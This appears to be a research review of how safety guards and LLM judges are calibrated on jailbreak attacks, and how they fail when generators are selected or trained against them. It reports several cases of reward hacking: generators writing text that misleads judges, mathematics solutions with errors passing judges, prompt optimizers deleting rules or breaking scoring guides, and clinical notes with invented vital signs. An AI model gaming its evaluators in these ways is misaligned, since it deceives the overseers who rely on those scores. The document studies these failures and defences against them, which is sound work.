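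| Guard | Plain requests | Attack prompts | Responses, with plain request | Responses, with attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% | 26.1% | 21.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% | 18.0% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 12.8% | 13.1% |
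| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 17.7% | 12.9% |

WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 2 were the three best calibrated guards on plain requests, but attacks raised their ECE by 29 to 37 percentage points. The first Llama Guard was already badly calibrated without attacks, and both Aegis guards were somewhat better calibrated on attack prompts than on plain requests.

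On data from attacks, the six guards that label both prompts and responses were much better calibrated on responses, with an average ECE of 20.5%, compared with 50.8% on prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks change prompts more than they change responses. The mix of labels may also contribute to the gap. The attack prompts are probably all harmful, so a guard that tends to answer "safe" does badly on them, while the responses include many refusals, for which "safe" is correct. On the other benchmarks, four of the six guards were better calibrated on prompts than on responses.

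WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on attack prompts even though its F1 score there, 92.8%, was the highest of the six. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags.) If every attack prompt is harmful, precision is 100%, and this F1 score means that WildGuard caught 87% of them and missed 13%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 21 of the 34.9 points must then come from underconfidence. The first Llama Guard's ECE of 69.3% must come mostly from overconfidence, because a guard choosing between two verdicts never has confidence below 0.5 in the one it chooses.

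Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. Across ten response models, Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% for Llama 2 to 49.4% for Solar. Each model supplied only 33 to 69 responses, so chance inflates these figures, but it can't explain a range of 39 points. Llama Guard's F1 was also lowest on Llama 2's responses, at 44.4%. Both results probably arose because Llama 2 refused most attacks, so a guard that confidently answered "safe" was usually right even though it missed many of the few harmful responses. On GPT-4's responses, which were clear refusals, all nine guards had an ECE of zero.

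### What two repairs achieved

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and applied it everywhere else. They also tried *contextual calibration*, which needs no labels. The user gives the guard a blank input, treats its verdict probabilities $p_0$ as bias, and divides them out:

$$\frac{\hat p(\text{unsafe})}{\hat p(\text{safe})}=\frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})}\times\frac{p_0(\text{safe})}{p_0(\text{unsafe})}$$

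WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199. The table lists each guard's multiplier and its ECE on attack prompts.

| Guard | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | Raw | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 199 | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90 | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
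| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama Guard | 3.1 | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Aegis Permissive | 1.1 | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.4 | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Average | | 50.8% | 49.1% | 43.9% |

(The paper prints averages of 54.0%, 52.1% and 43.3%, which don't match its own rows.)

Contextual calibration helped the guards it pushed towards "unsafe" and hurt the only one it pushed towards "safe". On a set of harmful prompts, any push towards "unsafe" is likely to help, so the improvement is weak evidence that the method corrects a real bias. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where 69% of prompts are safe, contextual calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

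For responses to attacks, contextual calibration raised the average ECE of the nine guards from 20.3% to 24.6%. Temperature scaling instead lowered it to 18.1%, but the whole improvement came from Llama Guard 2 and 3. The other seven guards got slightly worse on average.

Temperatures fitted on data similar to the test data worked better. On prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, the temperature from XSTest only lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.5% to 20.4%. A temperature fitted on 100 labelled items from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 16.4%.

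### Newer guards

Later studies cover newer guards, but most mix attacks with other material or measure only accuracy. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared six general-purpose models with four guards on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, one of which includes attack prompts. The guards were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, though several missed more harmful content outside the categories they were built for. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This reduction is far larger than the one Liu and colleagues achieved, probably because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so there was no distribution shift between fitting and testing.

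Newer guards are not reliably calibrated either. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard on benchmarks they had not trained on, compared with 8.8% for their own guard, which scores how well each label explains the text. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the input rather than attacking it, for example by using records of an AI agent's actions. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one unfamiliar format. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration.

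A low overall ECE can hide severe miscalibration on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied three small classifiers, not language-model judges, that look for malicious instructions hidden in documents. On a test set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 6.2% overall and 90.7% on the attacks alone. Attacks made up only 7% of the items, so even an error of 0.9 on every attack adds only about 6 points to the overall ECE. Hu found the opposite imbalance in Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most items and had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

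Two studies of accuracy suggest that newer guards still make many errors on attacks. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards on 13 datasets, most of them attacks. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 68% of items and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B on 69%, averaged over the datasets, and each missed nearly half of what it should have flagged. *MultiBreak* (2026) used the same two guards to measure attack success rates, and their results differed by about 30% for two response models. If this means percentage points, at least one of the guards was wrong on 15% or more of those responses.

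Most of these confidences come from token probabilities, but *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that adversarial inputs can also shift the confidence models state in words.

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest human check of safety judges on attack outputs. The researchers attacked four open-weight models using 100 HarmBench requests. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

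On a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, many judges did little better than chance. When the attack was just a direct request, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the scores of the judge JailJudge separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

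The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step from rating 1 to rating 5. If so, ratings 3 to 5, which count as harmful, can cover at most 60% of responses. The judges' overall accuracy is also inconsistent, given as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

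The main weakness of the design is that the team labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had scored above 0.5 on its harm scale of 0 to 1. This saved effort, because most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal, but it left out the responses that judges get right most easily. Suppose an attack produces 900 clear refusals and 100 responses that StrongREJECT flags. A judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the rest is right about 95% of the time overall, but only about 50% of the time in this audit. In Liu and colleagues' tests on attack outputs that no judge had filtered, the same HarmBench classifier had an F1 between 70.6% and 100% for each of the ten response models, though the classifier's developers had also used that dataset as a validation set when they built the classifier.

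The audit provides much stronger evidence about false positives. Only 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, even though the labelling rules favoured the judge by allowing a response to count as harmful if it tried to comply but got the facts wrong. Schwinn and colleagues therefore multiply each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

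The correction may be too large, because an attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags *any* response to a request, and several flagged responses are better evidence than one. If errors were independent, which is unlikely for responses to the same request, a precision of 22% would imply a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful, and a 92% chance for ten.

The audit measured accuracy rather than confidence, but it labelled only responses with a StrongREJECT score above 0.5. Of these, 22% were harmful, so anyone who read the score as a probability of harm would have been overconfident by at least 0.28 on average, though StrongREJECT's developers meant it as a rating of harm. Agreement between judges was no more reliable as a measure of confidence, since on several requests the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

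Schwinn and colleagues also tracked the attacks during optimization and found no clear rise in human-rated harm or in the judges' scores. However, the filter removed most refusals, including those from early in an attack, so it would hide any progress from refusing to complying. They acknowledge that the filter probably explains why rated harm was already high at the start. The result also doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model against a judge.

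Labelling only flagged responses also can't reveal harmful responses that a judge missed, and for some judges these are the larger problem. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters mistook compliance for evasion so often that one of them understated attack success more than twentyfold. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used human labels and found the opposite pattern in a judge, which marked many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. Auditors therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each judge.

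Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, avoided the filter by having one person recheck 10% of all replies from twelve models, about 80 per model. Chance-corrected agreement between the judge and this person ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest for the models on which attacks succeeded most often. Across models, the judge's confidence correlated only weakly with this agreement (0.31), and twelve models are too few to distinguish that correlation from zero.

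## Experiments that select or train responses against the judge

Some of the attacks in the safety audits kept whichever response a judge had scored highest. Developers do the same in *best-of-n selection*, where a generator writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward used to train the generator. Selection changes neither the judge nor the generator, so simple arithmetic is enough to work out its effect on calibration.

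### Selection without training

Suppose each response is an independent draw, and a response with score s has the same chance g(s) of being right whatever the prompt. If the system looks only at the scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$ and picks response I, then

$$P(\text{response } I \text{ is right}\mid S_1,\dots,S_n)=g(S_I)$$

The scores of the rejected responses carry no information about the selected one. If responses scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time before selection, then selected responses scored 0.9 are also right 90% of the time, for any n. Selection changes only how often each score occurs.

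The new mix can still increase calibration error if the judge is miscalibrated at the top of its scale. For example, a judge might give its highest score, 0.99, to 1% of responses, of which half are right, and be perfectly calibrated on everything else. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.01 × 0.49, or about 0.005. If the highest-scoring of 64 draws is selected, it has a score of 0.99 in 47% of cases, so the ECE on selected responses is about 0.23.

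Calibration can also fail when the same score corresponds to different accuracy on different prompts. Suppose a judge gives only high and low scores, and half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On an easy prompt, a sampled response scores high with probability 0.8, and high-scoring responses are always right. On a hard prompt, a sampled response scores high with probability 0.2, and high-scoring responses are right half the time.

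| Draws per prompt | Chance of a high score, easy prompt | Chance of a high score, hard prompt | Selected high scorers that are right | All prompts with a right, high-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 90% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.59 | 81% | 65% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 75% | 74% |

A high score warrants a confidence of 0.9 with single draws but only 0.75 with selection from 16 draws, although neither model has changed. Easy prompts supply 80% of the high scores among single draws but only about half after selection, because nearly every hard prompt now produces a high score too. The answers did get better, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the growing overconfidence.

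The rejected draws now help to show which prompts are hard. A high-scoring draw is right 53% of the time if it is the only one of four to score high, 75% if two do, 97% if three do and 99.8% if all four do. A developer who doesn't want to model this can fit the recalibration map on responses selected with the same n as in practice.

### What training adds

In theory, reinforcement learning can behave much like selection. Developers often penalize the generator for moving far from its original behavior. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use the known optimum of this penalized objective:

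$$\pi_f(y)\propto \pi(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)}$$

Here π is the original generator, f is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization. If two responses to the same prompt have the same reward, optimization doesn't change their relative probabilities. The share of right answers at a given score on a given prompt therefore stays the same. The only problems are the two from the last section, that rare top scores become common and that more of them come from hard prompts.

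Optimizing a generator against a judge can make a rare kind of overrated response common. Suppose the judge overrates 1% of a generator's responses to a prompt, giving them a reward 1 point above all the others. At β = 5, responses of this kind make up 60% of the optimized generator's output. A developer who had labelled 100 responses from the original generator would have seen about one of them.

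Actual training differs from this because it adjusts weights that all prompts share. A habit that earns reward on one problem can spread to others, and the generator can start writing responses it almost never wrote before. The share of right answers at a given score can then change even for a single prompt. If it does, a recalibration map fitted before training no longer describes the judge.

Most published error rates can't show how a verifier's errors change during training, because almost all of them come from fixed sets of outputs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors. The review cites one verifier, working without a reference answer, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. This compares different generators rather than one generator during training, but training is meant to make a generator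 stronger, so the verifier may also catch fewer wrong answers as training proceeds. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against verifiers with systematic errors and found that these errors could only slow learning, keep accuracy below what a perfect verifier allows, or eventually make accuracy fall.

### A judge recalibrated before training

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) recalibrated judges and then trained generators against them. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model answered 33% of 200 held-out problems correctly and the larger answered 61%. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each received a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and judged whether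 the final answer was correct.

The reward was the judge's probability of "Yes" after Platt scaling. Wang fitted the scaling for each judge on labelled solutions that the two generators wrote before training, then froze it. Training used GRPO, which samples several solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each step sampled eight solutions for each of eight problems, with no penalty for moving away from the original generator.

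For each pair of generator and judge, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the generator's correct solutions before training. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that scored above that fixed threshold. The table gives this rate before training and in steps 101–150, along with the generator's accuracy on the held-out problems at step 150.

| Judge | Generator | AUROC before training | False acceptance | Held-out accuracy |
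|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
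| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 0.61 → 0.44 |

False acceptance rose in all 12 pairs, and average held-out accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points in any pair during training. When trained with the weakest judges, the 0.5B generator lost most of its ability to solve the problems.

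The wrong solutions that passed the judges were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent prose rather than strange strings of tokens. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B generator added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge gave the solution a recalibrated score of 0.82. In the 220 accepted solutions the study examined individually, the first error was a faulty plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity, as in Tim's $42, in 28.

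### How much an acceptance was worth

Wang doesn't report how often accepted solutions were right, but Bayes' rule gives an estimate from the published figures. Let a be the share of solutions that are right, T the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong ones that it accepts:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{aT}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

Take the 0.5B generator and the Qwen2.5-3B judge. In the first ten steps, 24% of the training solutions were right, so the estimate at the start is

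$$\frac{0.24\times0.80}{0.24\times0.80+0.76\times0.265}\approx0.49$$

For steps 101–150, F is 0.86. Wang shows the accuracy for those steps only as a curve, without an exact figure, but it can't have averaged more than 0.39, the highest value for any ten-step stretch. T can't be more than 1. The estimate is therefore at most

$$\frac{0.39\times1}{0.39\times1+0.61\times0.86}\approx0.43$$

If accuracy had dropped to 0.25, the held-out figure at step 150, the result would be 0.28.

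The ratio T/F shows the change more clearly because it doesn't depend on the generator's accuracy. Before training, the judge's acceptance multiplied the odds that a solution was right by 0.80/0.265, or about 3, and afterward by at most 1/0.86, or about 1.2. By the same calculation, the factor fell for all 12 pairs. For the 0.5B generator and the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 5.0 to at most 2.1. However, this generator's training accuracy also rose, so accepted solutions may have been right about as often as before.

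Wang did not measure calibration error during training. The acceptance threshold for the 0.5B generator and the 3B judge was a recalibrated score of only 0.24. At step 150 the judge accepted 91% of the held-out solutions, and 25% were right. The average score could have been about 0.25, in which case the judge would not have been overconfident on average. Individual wrong solutions with scores of 0.55 and 0.68 make this unlikely, but the published results don't rule it out.

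### What the judge's errors caused

Accuracy could have stayed flat under the judges because the training recipe might not have worked with any reward, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the 1.5B generator gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges. The 0.5B generator gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of progress may have had nothing to do with them. However, its accuracy stayed at about 32% with the answer key, so its collapse to 2% and 9% under the weakest judges can be attributed to those judges.

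Accuracy on the training problems did rise early on, which could mislead a developer who watched only that number. It was measured on random samples, while the held-out test used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 0.5B generator's sampled accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 points, but its greedy accuracy had risen by less than one. The sampled gain came mostly from the samples becoming more like the greedy answers.

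False acceptance tended to rise less for judges with a higher AUROC before training. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between that AUROC and the rise in false acceptance, as a share of the largest possible rise, was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, false acceptance rose less for the larger judge. Size was a poor predictor across families, because false acceptance rose much less for Qwen's 7B judge than for OLMo's.

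Wang also asked whether the gap in ability between the judge and the generator matters more than the judge's own quality. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge in the pair with the larger gap was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger gap protected the judge. But 12 pairs that share judges and generators are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality.

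To find a test that could predict the damage before training, Wang screened eight candidates on the first eight pairs. The best predictor was a calibration measure, the slope of correctness on the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with the eventual damage was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUROC. Wang then fixed the prediction rule and tested it on three new judges. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUROC ordered all three correctly. The result is inconclusive because a random ordering would get all three right one time in six.

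The study covers one kind of problem, and its judges answered without reasoning. It also left out the penalty that normally keeps a generator close to its starting point.

### Calibration error measured during training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured calibration on the solutions that a generator wrote during training. The generator, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 competition mathematics problems for 100 steps of GRPO. A program checked every solution against the answer key and logged the result, which was not used in the reward. Each run produced 25,600 labelled solutions.

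The experiment compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One uses the probabilities the model ordinarily assigns to the option letters. The other has an extra output layer, trained on general decision tasks, that turns the model's internal activations into a probability for each option. Both judges saw the options in both orders, and both had Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions written by four other models. A third run used the second judge on the 1,758 problems that the generator had solved in at most three of eight attempts before training.

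| | Option letters, all problems | Trained output layer, all problems | Trained output layer, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.11 |
| Average score minus accuracy | −0.13 to −0.09 | −0.06 to −0.04 | +0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.89 |

Here the score is the probability that a solution is correct. On the full set of problems, both judges scored solutions too low on average, and the gap hardly changed over the 100 steps. The judge with the trained output layer never overrated the generator on average, so it did not show the drift that Wang's results might suggest.

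On hard problems, the average score was 0.28 but only 17% of the solutions were right. Label shift explains this gap better than training against the judge, which probably wasn't the main cause because the share of wrong solutions that the judge marked as correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the run. Of the solutions used to fit the Platt scaling, 36% were right. The generator was probably right much more often than that on the full set, where the scores were too low, and much less often on the hard set, where they were too high. The same thing happens in the best-of-n example, where a high score on a hard prompt is weaker evidence of a right answer than the average suggests.

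Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the map on about a hundred labelled hard solutions. They haven't tested this in training.

Halving the judge's calibration error made little visible difference to the trained generator's accuracy. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the better calibrated judge and to 75.5% with the worse calibrated one. The difference of 1.3 points has a 95% interval of −0.5 to 3.1. Accuracy reached 76.9% with training on the answer key and 72.8% with training on random rewards.

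The training method helps explain why better calibration added so little. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all solutions to the same problem from each solution's reward, so if a judge scores every solution to a problem 0.1 too low, the error cancels out. Training depends on whether right solutions score above wrong ones within a problem, but in 57% of the groups all eight solutions were right or all eight were wrong. Wang's version also divides by the spread of the rewards in each group, which removes still more of the changes a recalibration map makes.

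Calibration may matter more for uses of the score other than selection, such as reinforcement learning. *SWE-RM* (2025) compares two verifiers for software-engineering agents. The verifiers were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one had about three times the ECE of the other and was also worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones. The verifier with the higher ECE gave misleading signals in reinforcement learning, which the paper attributes to both faults together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

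Agnihotri and Kapoor's results are the most direct evidence on calibration during optimization, but they come from a company testing its own judge on mathematics alone, with one small generator and one random seed. The judge was also much larger than the generator and better at ranking solutions than any of Wang's judges, so its stability may be due more to its strength than to its calibration.

### Judges that reason before scoring

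Most requests to chatbots, unlike math problems, have no answer key that would show researchers when a judge has overrated a response. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, therefore treated one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of truth. It scored responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale of 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The team then trained three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

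Generators trained against judges that didn't reason ended up with nearly perfect scores from those judges and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original generator and detailed scoring criteria written by gpt-oss-120b also failed to prevent it.

With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, which usually counts as success in such experiments. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that one generator had learned to write text that misled the judge instead of answering the user. The text also misled gpt-oss-120b, even after they rewrote its instructions to warn it about the trick. The same generator did extremely well on a public creative writing benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge.

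Agreement on a fixed test poorly predicted the results of training against a judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, an 8B reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a 14B judge that used the written criteria without reasoning scored 89.7. Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores rose when responses were trained against the 8B judge and fell when they were trained against the 14B judge. Reasoning judges that hadn't been trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning led to the same failure as judges that didn't reason.

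Liu and colleagues measured scores rather than confidence, but their study is relevant to calibration because many of the tests in earlier sections treat a stronger model's verdicts as correct. If optimization produces responses that exploit an error both models make, the smaller judge can look well calibrated on useless responses.

### Optimizing prompts instead of weights

An optimizer can exploit a judge without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Most of the work was contract review, and one test set covered code quality.

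In one case, part of the score depended on whether a judge ruled that the agent's explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer's instructions had the agent open every explanation with a block of words the judge favored. The pass rate on that part rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Other failures came from the system around the judge. An optimizer replaced a code judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's output and filled in 3 out of 5 for every score. Because human scores clustered near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt. In another case, a data error had marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent kept flagging the omission, so the optimizer deleted the agent's tax rules.

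Wahi also tuned the code judge itself. The tuned judge exactly matched the human scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of all 54. Such a drop is common when a prompt is selected on a small sample, and anyone who fits a judge's confidence to a few dozen labels should expect something similar. Of six versions, only the one that made the judge write its reasons before its score clearly beat the original, though the gain was just three directories out of 54.

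The evidence is anecdotal. The test sets contain between 9 and 100 cases, most results come from single runs, and a language model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories. The report doesn't measure confidence. It is useful mainly as a list of ways a score can rise without any real improvement. Wahi's easiest safeguard, which would work in many settings, is to plant a few test cases that no honest answer can pass and investigate if the system passes them.

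### From ensembles to better-placed labels

In 2023 the leading proposal against this kind of exploitation was an *ensemble*. A developer trains several reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree, on the theory that a response that gets an undeserved high score from one model will not get one from the rest. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite two papers from that period, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and *Helping or Herding?*. The subtitle of the second says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

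If five models each accept 20% of wrong responses and their errors are independent, all five will accept the same wrong response only 0.03% of the time. If they make the same errors, this rises to 20%, and their agreement looks like high confidence. Models trained on similar data are likely to be closer to the second case.

Some researchers have since trained judges to reason or to output better probabilities, as in the studies above. Others defer uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues study which responses experts should label for recalibration when they can label only a few.

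Labelling the generator's ordinary responses is the obvious choice, and it is what Wang did. It works badly when the judge overrates something rare, because the labels miss it and training then finds it. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*:

1. Optimize a copy of the generator against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample responses from this copy, with extra weight on the less likely ones.
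3. Have experts label them, and use the labels to correct the judge.
4. Train the original generator against the corrected judge.

The first step reveals the overrated responses before they can do damage. The second step includes extra weight because the copy may concentrate on one kind of overrated response and leave others hidden.

They tested this on trivia questions where the user had endorsed a wrong answer. The generator, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with the user's mistake 3.1% of the time. They deliberately made the judge flawed by instructing it to reward agreement, and optimizing against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels from envelope sampling. Ordinary answers were correct 97% of the time, so labelling them mostly confirmed what the judge already had right.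 The team calculated these results from the formula for ideal optimization instead of training a model.

A second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, using an 8-billion-parameter judge to score how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, including invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician, and another model rewrote the judge's scoring guide using only eight labelled notes.

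| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Training with the corrected judge prevented the damage but barely improved quality over the untrained model. The 95% interval for the quality difference between the two trained versions is 0.049 to 0.150, so the choice of notes to label clearly mattered. As in Liu and colleagues' study, a language model supplied the ground truth, which weakens the result.

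The labels also have to come from outside the training loop. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) trained image generators against a judge that was frozen during each round and updated between rounds on its own labels. Each update briefly improved the judge's agreement with an outside panel, but peak agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

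## Trials of rules that accept confident verdicts and defer the rest

Without changing the judge, developers can set a confidence threshold λ, accept every verdict at or above it, and defer the rest to a stronger judge or a person.

If confidence were perfectly calibrated, a developer could set the threshold from costs alone. If a wrong verdict costs $10 and a reliable review costs $1, accepting a verdict with confidence c has an expected cost of $10 × (1 − c), so the developer should accept it when c is at least 0.9. Few judges are calibrated well enough for this, and Afrin and Shihab found that a calibration map fitted on other tasks can make such decisions worse. Most of the trials below therefore choose the threshold from labelled verdicts on the task itself, which only requires confidence to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

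### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues designed Simulated Annotators, their method of averaging over several prompts, for a rule that guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate α and a tolerable probability δ that the guarantee fails, then follows these steps:

1. Collect a sample of items with human verdicts and run the judge on them.
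2. Start at a high threshold, such as 0.999. Count the n verdicts with at least that confidence and the k of them that are wrong.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate of such verdicts.
4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The bound is the highest error rate R at which k or fewer errors in n verdicts would still have a probability of at least δ:

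$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda)=\sup\big\{R:\ P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\big\}$$

Here is an invented example with α and δ both set to 10%:

| Threshold | Accepted verdicts | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 140 | 11 | 7.9% | 11.6% | Fails |

The developer uses a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85 the observed error rate is still below 10%, but a true rate of 11.6% would produce 11 or fewer errors one time in ten. Small samples make the bound much looser. One error in 20 verdicts is also a 5% error rate, but the bound is 18.1%. Even with no errors, it takes 22 verdicts to bring the bound below 10%, so at least 22 verdicts must be above the starting threshold.

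The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample,

$$P(\text{verdict matches people}\mid c\ge\hat\lambda)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

Testing many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the procedure can select a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if it passes the first such threshold it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The guarantee's main assumption is that new items come from the same population as the labelled sample. The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted verdicts, so a judge that is very accurate on chat and poor on code can be wrong in far more than 10% of its accepted verdicts on code.

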